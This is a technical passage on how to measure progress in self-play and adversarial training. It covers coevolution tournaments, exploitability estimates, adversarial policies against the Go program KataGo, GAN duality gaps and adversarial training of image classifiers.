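Researchers in competitive coevolution, where two populations of programs or simulated animals evolve against each other, already struggled with these problems in the 1990s. Thomas Miconi later distinguished between local progress against current opponents, historical progress against earlier ones, and global progress against all possible ones. In the three-version cycle, local progress never stops, but there is no historical progress because version 3 loses to version 1.

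In the mid-1990s, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced CIAO (current individual against ancestral opponents) plots. Each generation's best individual plays the best opponents from all earlier generations, and the plot shows the results as a grid of shaded squares. If a population is improving steadily, its members do better the further back their opponents come from. If it is cycling, they do well against some past generations and badly against others, which produces stripes. The "tartan" plots in the title of Cartlidge and Bullock's paper are striped CIAO plots.

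CIAO plots can reveal only historical progress. The master tournament also tests individuals against opponents from later generations. In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano used it to study small wheeled robots. A predator scored 1 if it caught the prey and 0 otherwise, and the prey's score was the reverse, according to *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015). Nolfi and Floreano concluded that competition did not guarantee continuing improvement, since the populations could cycle between strategies.

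Even opponents from later in the run may share its blind spots. A stricter test uses opponents that evolved in a separate run, just as engineers test an ordinary model on examples kept out of training.

### The dominance tournament

A full master tournament is expensive, and counting wins can also give the wrong order. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004), in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, imagine a strategy A that beats 499 of 500 opponents and a strategy B that beats 498. The master tournament ranks A higher even if B beats A. They use a dominance tournament instead, which works as follows:

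- The champion of the first generation is the first dominant strategy.
- Each later champion plays the existing dominant strategies until it loses to one of them.
- A champion that beats all of them becomes the next dominant strategy.

The number of dominant strategies is a progress measure that never falls and doesn't keep rising in a cycle. In the three-version example, versions 1 and 2 are the first two dominant strategies. Version 3 beats version 2 but loses to version 1, so it isn't dominant, and the count stays at 2 however long the cycle continues.

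Stanley and Miikkulainen applied the method to simulated robots that collected food and fought duels. Each comparison took 288 games from different starting positions. Testing every pair of the 500 champions in a run would have taken about 125,000 comparisons, or 36 million games. Their runs produced only about 15 dominant strategies on average, so the dominance tournament needed at most about 7,500 comparisons. In practice it needed fewer, because a champion's testing stops at its first loss.

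The levels corresponded to differences in strength. A strategy one level above another won about 50 more of their 288 games than it lost, and a strategy 15 levels above won about 200 more, a win rate of 85%. In a stricter test, the final dominant strategy of each of the 13 main runs played the dominant strategies of the other runs. On average, it could beat strategies up to 91% of the way up the other runs' rankings. These opponents had evolved separately, so this is evidence of global as well as historical progress.

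Counting dominant strategies can still misjudge progress. A dominant strategy has only had to beat the earlier dominant strategies, so it may lose to a champion that never became dominant. A much better strategy also isn't counted if it loses to even one earlier dominant strategy. Because the robots trained against past champions as well as current ones, the results don't show that training against current champions alone would have produced the same steady rise.

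### Filtering out local progress

Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, changed the training algorithm to favour global progress. They evolved 80 simulated predator robots and 80 prey for 150,000 generations. In each phase of 100 generations, 10 robots from one population evolved against 10 opponents from the other. The algorithm then tested the original 80 robots and the 10 evolved ones against all 80 opponents, and kept the best 80. A robot that improved against its 10 training opponents but got worse against the other 70 would tend to drop out.

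The algorithm grouped opponents that were vulnerable to the same robots and chose the best from each group for training. It also gave more weight to success against strong opponents. Simione and Nolfi compared it with a simplified version that lacked these two features, and with ordinary coevolution, in which every robot trained against all the opponents, with no opponents held back for testing. They ran each algorithm five times.

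The predators' scores against their contemporaries fell during the run, so on an ordinary fitness curve they would have appeared to be getting worse. But the final predators scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000, compared with 0.25 against prey from their own generation. The final prey also did better against early predators than against the final ones. Both populations had improved, and the prey had improved more.

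To look for global progress, Simione and Nolfi tested robots from successive generations against opponents from the final generation. By this measure, predators kept improving until about generation 80,000 and prey until about 120,000. The figures for the simplified algorithm were similar, at 90,000 and 110,000, while ordinary coevolution produced no consistent historical or global progress. With only five runs per algorithm, the statistical tests could have missed small gains after these generations.

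The full version had a clearer advantage over the simplified one when predators and prey from different algorithms competed. Its predators scored significantly higher against prey from the other two algorithms than against its own prey, and its prey likewise scored significantly higher against the other algorithms' predators than against its own. The full version therefore produced opponents that were harder to beat.

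Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, compared four algorithms in a similar predator–prey task. The algorithms used different combinations of three ideas: storing past opponents, choosing stored opponents that are strong and varied, and discarding local improvements, which help only against current opponents. All four produced global progress in the long run, but they differed significantly in how fast they progressed and how often they slipped back. The best was the "Generalist" algorithm, which discards local improvements. This result is encouraging for self-play, but it comes from one task, and an algorithm that improves over the whole run can still get worse for a while.

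### Archives

The simplest way to prevent a program from forgetting how to beat old opponents is to keep training against them. In the 1990s, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a "hall of fame", an archive of the best individual from each generation. Simione and Nolfi report that training against such an archive can produce historical progress (against past opponents) without global progress (against opponents in general). In Nolfi and Floreano's experiments, robots trained against the whole archive got better at beating the robots in it but were less effective than robots trained without an archive. They had probably adapted too closely to a limited set of past opponents.

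In 2004, Edwin de Jong designed an archive that stores candidate strategies and the opponents that serve as tests for them. A new candidate replaces an old one only if it does at least as well on every stored test and better on at least one. Otherwise both can stay, provided the tests distinguish them. This guarantees progress in the sense that the archive as a whole never loses an ability that its tests have recorded.

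In the three-version cycle, each version beats an opponent that neither of the others beats, so the archive keeps all three. When training returns to a copy of version 1, the archive already contains an equally good candidate and doesn't grow. An engineer who watched the archive would see that progress had stopped, even though each new version still beat the last.

The guarantee requires a set of tests that can grow without limit. If the archive gains one test per generation and each generation's new candidate plays every test once, 1,000 generations take about 500,000 games. Random results increase the number of games needed, because a single game no longer settles whether a candidate passes a test. De Jong also developed versions that limit the size of the archive, including MaxSolve, which keeps the agents that perform best against the stored opponents. These versions take less computation,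 but a discarded test can no longer be used to detect that an ability has been lost.

Using randomly generated opponents avoids the need for an archive and constantly supplies new tests, but these opponents do not get stronger as training proceeds. Simione and Nolfi cite experiments with the board game Othello in which this approach did much worse than a variant of MaxSolve.

In *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, Shi, Xie and Li (2025) keep a single "marker" opponent from earlier training. They score each individual partly against the marker and partly against current opponents, and replace the marker only when certain conditions are met. In rock-paper-scissors, strategies drifted slightly away from equilibrium under ordinary evolution but approached it with the marker. An optimistic gradient method got even closer, but did worse than the marker method in a version with 100 strategies. A fixed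 reference can thus stabilise training as well as measure it, although the marker stays fixed only until the algorithm replaces it.

### From StarCraft to badminton

DeepMind faced the same problem on a much larger scale with AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes its training league. The main agents played against themselves and past members of the league, with more games against those they found hard to beat. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league. Saved copies of the exploiters joined the league, so the main agents had to learn to beat them too.

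DeepMind measured forgetting by tracking each agent's lowest win rate against any past version. This minimum reveals a very bad matchup that an average could hide. In a comparison of training methods, plain self-play produced a high Elo rating but did worse on this measure than methods that also used past opponents. The final AlphaStar agents were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, which is better evidence of general strength than wins within the league.

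In OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), teams of simulated agents learned hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders learned to build shelters, seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and hiders learned to lock the ramps away. Reward could not show whether the agents were still learning, and Baker and colleagues argued that a rising rating wouldn't show whether they had learned something new or refined an old skill, so OpenAI tested for progress outside the game.

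The researchers therefore gave trained agents five new tasks that tested skills such as memory and construction, and let them continue learning. Agents that had played hide-and-seek learned faster and reached higher scores than two comparison groups in three of the tasks, but not in the other two. Unlike the opponents in hide-and-seek, the tasks stayed the same, so scores were comparable across training. But the tasks measured only the skills the researchers had thought to test, and an agent could get better at hide-and-seek without improving on any of them.

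*ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) reports both a table of results and a rating curve for agents trained to play simulated badminton. Ding saved copies of the agents during training and played them against 30 fixed opponents taken from different stages of a run, with 200 rallies per pairing. Later versions usually beat earlier ones, but in some parts of the table they did not, which suggests that the agents had developed different styles.

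Some of these patches may be due to chance. A win rate near 50% measured over 200 rallies has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and about one result in 20 will miss the true rate by more than that. Several neighbouring results that point the same way are stronger evidence of a cycle than a single surprising match.

Ding used Elo-style ratings to summarise the results, not to reward the agents, and compared them across five runs. When agents trained mainly against recent opponents, their ratings levelled off after about 3 million training steps. Agents that switched at that point to a broader mix of old and new opponents kept improving until about 5 or 6 million. Both groups faced common opponents, so the difference isn't simply a result of rating them in separate pools.

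All the opponents came from within the project, so the ratings can't show how the agents would do against an independently trained program. Ding also compared the agents with professional players, but only through statistics such as rally length and where shots landed. The agents played shorter rallies than the professionals and aimed for the sidelines more often, perhaps because the simulation let them hit with unrealistic precision.

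## How is exploitability estimated when best responses cannot be computed exactly?

Unlike ratings, exploitability does not depend on a pool of opponents, but engineers can only estimate it in a game as large as Go. They freeze a copy of the player, train an exploiter to beat it, and use the exploiter's winnings as the estimate.

Exploitability takes a maximum over all possible opponents, and the exploiter is only one of them. On average it can therefore win at most as much as a best response, so

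estimate = exploitability − shortfall,

where the shortfall is the difference between what a best response would win and what the exploiter wins. It is never negative, and nobody can measure it without knowing the best response. The estimate is therefore a lower bound. A high estimate proves that the player is weak, because the exploiter actually beats it. A low estimate may mean that the player is strong or that the exploiter is weak.

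Suppose an engineer attacks two checkpoints, and the later one is in fact worse. The figures here are invented:

| Checkpoint | True exploitability | Exploiter's training games | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.40 | 10 million | 0.35 |
| Late | 0.60 | 1 million | 0.15 |
| Late | 0.60 | 10 million | 0.50 |

If the engineer spends ten million games attacking the early checkpoint and one million attacking the late one, the exploitability estimate falls from 0.35 to 0.15 and the run appears to be improving. If both attacks get ten million games, the estimate rises from 0.35 to 0.50. Equal budgets can still mislead, because one checkpoint can be harder to attack than another without being less exploitable.

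Chance can also push a measured value above the true one. If 20 exploiters each play 100 games with an even chance of winning each one, the best will typically win about 59. An engineer who keeps the best exploiter should therefore measure it again on new games.

### Exact values in smaller games

Finding a best response is easier than finding an equilibrium, because the opponent's strategy is fixed. A program can work backwards from the end of the game and pick the move with the highest expected payoff at each decision. In a game with hidden information, it has to pick one move for each information state, which is a group of positions the player can't tell apart. To calculate the expected payoff, it weights each position in the group by how likely chance and the opponent's strategy are to lead to it.

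Exact best responses take longer to compute in larger games. According to *Approximate exploitability*, computing one takes 30 microseconds in Leduc poker. The calculation is barely feasible in two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible in the no-limit version, which has about 10¹⁶⁰.

Researchers therefore mostly tested learning algorithms in tiny games such as Leduc, which has 936 information states, or in matches between programs. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) object to both methods. Success in a tiny game requires choosing actions with precise probabilities in a few recurring situations, whereas a large game requires sound play in millions of situations the player has never met. Match results are hard to interpret because they can be nontransitive.

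Researchers wrote software that computes exact exploitability in five larger games, each with 6 to 27 million information states. One is liar's dice, with two five-sided dice per player. The other four are the standard and "abrupt" versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex, played on a three-by-three board without seeing the opponent's moves. A player who tries an occupied cell chooses again in the standard versions but loses the turn in the abrupt ones.

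The software converts the two players' strategies into vectors x and y, so that the first player's expected payoff is xᵀAy for a very large matrix A. It uses Ay to find the first player's best response and −Aᵀx to find the second player's. Once it has these vectors, picking the best moves takes time proportional to the number of information states. The software generates the entries of A as needed instead of storing them, and the whole calculation takes 30 to 90 seconds on ordinary hardware.

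Rudolph and colleagues used it to compare seven learning algorithms. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each algorithm in each game, with three runs per combination. They then repeated the best five combinations ten times with new random seeds, so that lucky runs would not decide the result. This came to 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. Measured by final exploitability, the algorithms ranked as follows:

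- Three general-purpose policy-gradient methods, PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent (MMD), did best and were roughly equal.
- R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash, and NFSP, a neural-network version of fictitious play, matched them in a few cases but usually did worse.
- PSRO did poorly in three of the games, but some of its runs found an exact equilibrium in standard dark Hex.
- ESCHER, which adapts a regret-minimizing algorithm for poker, was uncompetitive in every game.

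In dark Hex, the first player can always win without randomising, so a single good best response is already an equilibrium strategy for that player. This may explain PSRO's success in the game.

The ranking is surprising because plain self-play can cycle, and researchers designed the other four algorithms to avoid this. The settings seem to matter a great deal. The policy-gradient methods did best on average with a bonus for unpredictable play between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas popular software libraries set it to 0.01 or lower by default. Earlier comparisons may therefore have tested these methods with too small a bonus.

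Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of the five games are similar, that they tested only the original version of PSRO although dozens of variants exist, and that preliminary experiments suggested all the algorithms would keep improving after 10 million steps. The networks were also far from perfect play. In a check of the MMD code on phantom tic-tac-toe, the version with hidden moves, MMD's exploitability was about 0.14 when measured with trained opponents, while a solver that stores a separate strategy for every information state got below 0.001.

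### Local best response in poker

No-limit poker is too large to compute a best response exactly, but players know enough about the game to build a reasonable exploiter by hand. Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling's local best response tracks how likely the opponent is to hold each possible hand, given the opponent's strategy and bets so far. It then looks a short way ahead and values the resulting positions as if the opponent would only call from then on.

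This simple method beat a surprising number of winners of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, but its results depend on which actions it may consider. It sometimes won more when it could only fold or call than when it could also raise. A true best response never does worse with more options, since it can ignore the extra ones, so the search that included raises must have missed a better strategy that the narrower search found.

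*Approximate exploitability* compares local best response with a learned exploiter on three bad poker strategies whose exact values are known. The game is a simplified no-limit hold'em, and the figures are in big blinds (the larger forced bet) per game.

| Strategy | Learned exploiter | Local best response | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 1.61 | 2.31 | 2.33 |
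| Move at random | 8.71 | 5.69 | 8.80 |

Local best response does well against a player who always calls, because its assumption about the opponent is then correct. It finds only 65% of the possible gain against random play, which takes several moves of planning to exploit fully. The learned exploiter does well against random play but poorly against always calling, which it rates as only slightly more exploitable than always folding when the true difference is about 55%. Apart from sampling error, both methods give lower bounds, so the higher figure is always the better estimate, and using it for each strategy gives values within about 1% of the exact ones.

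### Learning a best response

The learned exploiter needs no knowledge of poker. Against an opponent whose strategy is fixed, a two-player game becomes an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The method in *Approximate exploitability* combines a neural network with tree search, as AlphaZero does. At each move, the exploiter samples possible hidden cards for the opponent, weighted by the opponent's known strategy. It then simulates how play might continue and chooses a move. The network learns to predict the results of the search and the game.

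In Leduc poker, where exact values are available, the network version found 4.07 of a possible 4.74 against random play. Against a player trained with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, it found 4.46 of a possible 4.78. The estimates differ by 0.39 but the exact values differ by only 0.04, so almost all of the apparent difference between the two players comes from how well the exploiter did against each.

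A chess experiment failed more completely. The exploiter learned to beat an AlphaZero-style program saved after 50,000 training updates, but not versions saved after 100,000 or more. The paper suggests that the exploiter had nothing to learn from because it never won a game against the later versions. This is more likely than exploitability having vanished, as it would appear to have done on a graph, because the fully trained network without search could not beat even the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish.

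Chess also raises a problem with exploitability itself. If a program always plays the same moves, a best response either has a winning line or doesn't, so a strong program with one obscure losing line can be exactly as exploitable as one that resigns at once. *Approximate exploitability* therefore suggests also measuring how much training an exploiter needs to win.

The gain that an exploiter finds is a lower bound on the gain of a best response, but the compute it uses is an upper bound on the minimum needed for a successful attack. A rise in the compute used can therefore mean that the player has become more robust or that the attackers have become less efficient.

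### Go programs

The best-known attacks of this kind are on KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an exploiter that could not see the parameters of KataGo's network but could run it to predict KataGo's replies during its own search. The exploiter first trained against an early version of KataGo that played without search, and moved to stronger versions whenever it won often enough. This curriculum gave it something to learn from at every stage, which the chess exploiter had lacked.

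Training the first exploiter took 20 days of computing time on one graphics processor (GPU), or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early and lose under the scoring rules. The exploiter lost all 1,000 games once a rule restricted when KataGo could pass.

Wang and colleagues then trained another exploiter against the protected program, using about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14% of KataGo's training compute. The exploiter gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to play much better than the best humans, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million. KataGo's predicted chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

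The exploiter beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, yet even amateurs easily beat the exploiter, so the results form a cycle. Under Elo's formula, a 97% win rate against KataGo would put the exploiter about 600 points above it, which is far too high for a program that loses to amateurs.

The rating doesn't reveal the weakness because it averages over opponents. Suppose a program wins 99% of its games against each of 999 opponents and 3% against one more. The last opponent lowers its average win rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. But anyone who knows that opponent's strategy can use it. A Go expert on the research team learned the ring strategy from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

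### When defences seem to work

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original exploiter's win rate fell steadily, and by May 2023 it won none of 50 games against a version that searched only 32 positions per move. KataGo still had the weakness, but this could not be seen from the original exploiter's results alone. After Wang and colleagues trained the exploiter for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings.

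Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. One defence was to train KataGo against a series of exploiters over nine rounds. The other was to replace the convolutional network, which processes the board through local patterns, with a transformer. The table compares their results for ring attacks with the earlier ones.

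| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

Between May and December 2023, the exploiter's win rate rose from 47% to 65%, although the later KataGo had trained more than twice as much on ring positions. The exploiter had also trained for longer, and the win rate reflects both changes, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean the defence got worse.

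The opposite error occurred in the nine-round defence. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest exploiter and then trained the exploiter against the new KataGo. The exploiters from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did relatively badly against the versions they were meant to beat, so those versions looked robust. But the round 9 exploiter beat all of those versions, even when they used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier exploiters had got stuck during training and that KataGo was no more robust in those rounds.

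Running every saved exploiter against every checkpoint would catch this mistake. Each match gives a lower bound on the checkpoint's exploitability, so the highest bound is the best estimate. The extra games take little compute compared with training new exploiters. In the nine-round experiment, training the exploiters took 18 times as much compute as training the defender.

The final version's measured robustness depends on which exploiter it faces and how much it searches. A new exploiter, which had never played the intermediate versions and was trained with less than 5% of the defender's training compute, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The exploiter from round 9 still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move, so testing with the new exploiter alone would wrongly suggest that more search solves the problem.

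Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring, but one led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and then used a rule against repeating positions to stop it from recapturing. This attack was trained with 6% of the compute used to train the December 2023 version of KataGo, and it won 91% of games against that version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. It worked less well when KataGo searched more.

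The transformer also lost, so the convolutional network is unlikely to be the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because training against an opponent with the same weaknesses does not push a program to explore positions that would expose them. They note that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, so training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work.

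### The duality gap in GANs

Between 2018 and 2021, GAN researchers ran into the same difficulty with the duality gap, their name for exploitability. In the original GAN, the discriminator D gives each image a probability of being real. It tries to maximize

V = ½ E[log D(real)] + ½ E[log(1 − D(fake))],

where E denotes an average over images, and the generator G tries to minimize it.

The generator's loss can fall merely because the discriminator has got worse, so the duality gap compares each network with its worst opponent instead:

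duality gap = max V(D′, G) − min V(D, G′),

where D′ ranges over all discriminators and G′ over all generators. Grnarova and colleagues proved that a small gap guarantees good images. Against the best discriminator, V equals JSD − log 2, where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between the real and generated images that is zero only when their distributions match. If some generator could reproduce the real distribution exactly, it would keep V at or below −log 2 against any discriminator. The second term of the gap is therefore at most −log 2, and subtracting it gives

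duality gap ≥ JSD.

The true gap is at least as large as the JSD, but an estimate of the gap is only a lower bound on the true gap. The estimate can therefore be below the JSD, and even zero, while the images are poor.

To make the estimate, Grnarova and colleagues copy both networks at a checkpoint. They train the copy of the discriminator for a fixed number of steps against the frozen generator, and the copy of the generator against the frozen discriminator. The estimate is the difference between the two resulting values of V. They also suggest a version that needs less computation and uses the most damaging opponents among the run's saved checkpoints, but the worst opponent may never have appeared during training.

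Sidheekh and colleagues showed in 2020 that the copies can fail to move at all. Gradient descent stops wherever the gradient is zero, even if a player could do much better further away. Suppose the generator controls x and minimizes

V = −x² + 4xy − 3y²,

while the discriminator controls y and maximizes it, with both numbers between −1 and 1. If they start close enough to (0, 0), small simultaneous gradient steps take them there. Both gradients are zero at that point, so the copies stay put and the estimated gap is 0. But the generator could lower V from 0 to −1 by moving to x = 1 or x = −1, so the true gap is 1.

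To remedy this, they push each copy a small random distance away before training it. If the generator's copy starts at x = 0.01 and the step size is 0.1, x grows by 20% per step. The estimated gap is about 0.004 after 10 steps and reaches 1 after 26, when x hits its limit. The push avoids the zero gradient, but the estimate still depends on the training budget.

Sidheekh and colleagues tested the method on simple artificial data, deliberately making some runs converge, some diverge and some end in mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output. When training converged, the estimates with and without the push both settled near zero. They report that the version with the push distinguished successful training from failure more reliably, with little extra computation. Some estimates were slightly negative, although the true gap cannot be.

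### GANs that reach no Nash equilibrium

A large duality gap doesn't always mean poor images either. Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan (2021), in *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap*, trained a GAN on small photographs until it produced realistic images, then froze the discriminator and kept training the generator. The generator's loss fell further, so the networks had not reached a Nash equilibrium, but the images got visibly worse. This possible drop in loss increases the duality gap, although it shows only that a frozen discriminator is easy to fool.

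The proximal duality gap lets the discriminator respond before the new generator gets its score. It replaces V in the second term with

V^λ(D, G′) = max [V(D̃, G′) − λ‖D̃ − D‖²],

where D̃ is the adjusted discriminator and λ sets the penalty for moving away from D. A very large λ prevents any adjustment and gives back the ordinary gap. With λ = 0 the discriminator can respond freely, and the second term becomes the best score that any generator could achieve against its worst opponent. If some generator can match the data exactly, the gap is then exactly the JSD and no longer depends on the current discriminator.

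This version fits the purpose of a GAN better, since most users keep only the generator, but it is harder to estimate because each candidate generator needs its own search for an adjusted discriminator. Missing the best adjusted discriminator makes the estimated gap too large, and missing the best generator makes it too small, so the estimate is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

### The Wasserstein critic and fixed measures

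The Wasserstein GAN, introduced in 2017, provides a measure that takes less computation. It replaces the discriminator with a critic that gives each image a score instead of a probability, and it limits how quickly the score can change from one image to another. If the limit is a slope of 1, the largest possible difference between the average scores of real and generated images equals the Wasserstein distance. This is the minimum average distance the generated images would have to move to turn into the real ones. Training already computes the score difference, so engineers can plot it without training a separate exploiter.

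The score difference is again a lower bound on the distance, and equals it only if the critic is optimal. If every real data point is at 0 and every generated one is at 1, the best critic gives a difference of 1. If the generated points later move to 3 but the critic uses a slope of only 0.2, the difference falls to 0.6, although the generator has become worse. Engineers often enforce the slope limit indirectly, by restricting the size of the critic's parameters. Doubling the allowed slope doubles the best possible score difference, so values from runs with different limits aren't comparable.

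Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan present the loss curves of a Wasserstein GAN as an example of uninformative curves. In a run that converged, the generator's loss fell while the critic's loss rose. But the critic's loss is normally the negative of the score difference, so a shrinking distance would make it rise towards zero. Their example is therefore weaker evidence against the critic's loss than they suggest.

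Two other common measures avoid the search for an opponent by using a fixed image-recognition network. The Inception Score is high when this network classifies each generated image confidently and assigns the images to many different classes. The score is computed without the real images, so it can miss mode collapse. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the network's internal representations of real and generated images, under the doubtful assumption that each set of representations follows a normal distribution. Because the network is fixed, scores from different checkpoints are comparable. Both measures work only for images, and a generator can improve or deteriorate in ways that the recognition network doesn't detect.

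## Does adversarial training of classifiers have an objective that falls?

In a GAN, each network's opponent is another network that learns throughout the run. When engineers train an image classifier to resist attacks, the opponent is usually a short search that starts over for each image. If this search always found the worst attack, training would have an objective that falls, as ordinary training does.

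An attack here is a change to an image that is too small for people to notice but makes the classifier give the wrong answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the goal of resisting such attacks as a min-max problem. Let L(w, x + δ, y) be the loss of a classifier with parameters w on an image x with correct label y, after an attacker has added δ to the pixels. The worst-case loss is

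ρ(w) = the average over all images of max L(w, x + δ, y),

where δ ranges over all allowed changes. Training looks for the w that makes ρ(w) as small as possible. Usually the attacker can change every pixel, but none by more than a limit ε. For colour photographs, ε is often 8/255 on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1.

The worst-case loss resembles exploitability but measures only one side, the damage that the best attacker can do. Someone who wants a robust classifier needs to know only that. If ρ is close to zero, no allowed attack does much damage to the classifier's performance on the images that ρ covers.

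### Danskin's theorem

In each round of adversarial training, a program searches for the worst δ for each image, holds it fixed, and moves w against the gradient of the resulting loss. This ignores that the worst δ depends on w. Temporal-difference learning takes a similar shortcut with its targets, so its update is generally not a gradient. In adversarial training, the shortcut is harmless if the search finds the exact worst δ.

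The reason is a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions* (2020) states its conditions. The set of allowed changes must be compact, and the gradient of the loss with respect to w must exist and vary continuously with both w and δ. If a single change δ* gives the highest loss on an image, the gradient of that image's worst-case loss is

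∇L(w, x + δ*, y),

with δ* held fixed. A small change in w may shift the worst δ slightly, but δ* already maximizes the loss, so the shift has no first-order effect. With exact attacks and small steps, adversarial training is therefore gradient descent on ρ. Many neural networks contain functions with kinks, where the gradient jumps, so they meet the continuity condition only approximately.

When several attacks tie for worst, the rate at which ρ changes in a direction r is the largest value of r · ∇L among them. Training on only one of these attacks can then raise the worst-case loss. Suppose two attacks on an image cause losses of a + 3b and a − 3b, where the parameters a and b are currently 1 and 0. Both losses are 1. The gradient of the first is (1, 3), so a step of size 0.01 moves the parameters to (0.99, −0.03). The first loss falls to 0.90, but the second, which is now the worst case,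 rises to 1.08. Reducing a alone would have lowered both. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes this flaw in methods that rely on one attack per image.

If the loss is a convex function of w for every attack, ties matter less. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) shows that each step then follows a subgradient, the slope of a plane that touches ρ and never lies above it. A small enough subgradient step always brings w closer to the minimum of ρ, even if ρ itself rises. The distance to the minimum therefore measures progress, although nobody can compute it during training. Neural network losses are not convex, so they lack this guarantee.

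### Adapting fully to each attack

Danskin's theorem gives the slope of ρ only at the current parameters, so training should recompute the attack after each short step. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that if the model instead adapts fully to each attack before the attacker responds, these alternating best responses can fail to converge even for a linear classifier.

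The classifier predicts a label y, either 1 or −1, from the sign of w · x. Its loss is max(0, 1 − y w · x) plus a small penalty on large weights. The attacker can shift each feature of x by up to ε, and the worst attack shifts every feature by ε in the direction that lowers y w · x. Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if its average size is at most ε, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its relationship to the label.

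For example, suppose the three features of x always equal 2y, 0.5y and 0.5y, and ε is 1. The attacker can weaken the first feature but not reverse it, while the other two are non-robust. The table shows the losses, without the penalty, when the classifier first trains on unmodified data and then adapts to one attack per round.

| Round | Features during training, divided by y | Weights after training | Training loss | Worst-case loss |
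|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.44, 0.11, 0.11 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.67, −0.33, −0.33 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.18, 0.27, 0.27 | 0 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.67, −0.33, −0.33 | 0 | 1.33 |

From round 1 on, the classifier alternates between two sets of weights. Its training loss is always 0 because it fits the latest attack perfectly, but its worst-case loss is above 1, which means the next attack changes its answer. The classifier was more robust before adversarial training began.

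This game still has a good progress measure. Because the worst attack has a simple formula, so does the worst-case loss on each example:

max(0, 1 − y w · x + ε Σ|wᵢ|).

A program that minimizes this expression plus the small penalty finds the weights (1, 0, 0), whose worst-case loss is 0. Balcan and colleagues prove that direct minimization never puts weight on non-robust features in games of this kind. The classifier at the Nash equilibrium is unique and doesn't use them either. At equilibrium, the attacker shifts the non-robust features only as far as zero, so the classifier can learn nothing from them. Shifting them further would reverse their signal, and the classifier could exploit that.

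Balcan and colleagues also tested both methods on artificial data with 2,000 features, where the one robust feature matched the label 70% of the time. Direct minimization was 70% accurate with or without an attack. The alternating method was 100% accurate on unmodified data and 0% accurate under attack. On photographs of handwritten zeros and ones, the two methods were about equally robust when the model took one gradient step per attack. One extra step per attack lowered the alternating method's accuracy under attack by 10%, and two extra steps lowered it by almost 20%. This fits Danskin's theorem, which justifies only a short step. Standard adversarial training of neural networks takes one step per attack, so it is less prone to this problem.

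### Searches that miss the worst attack

For a neural network there is no formula for the worst attack, so a program has to search for it. The quickest search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of the largest allowed size:

δ = ε sign(∇ₓL),

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, usually from a random starting point, and brings δ back within the limit whenever it goes too far. Both methods can miss the worst attack, because the loss can have many separate peaks.

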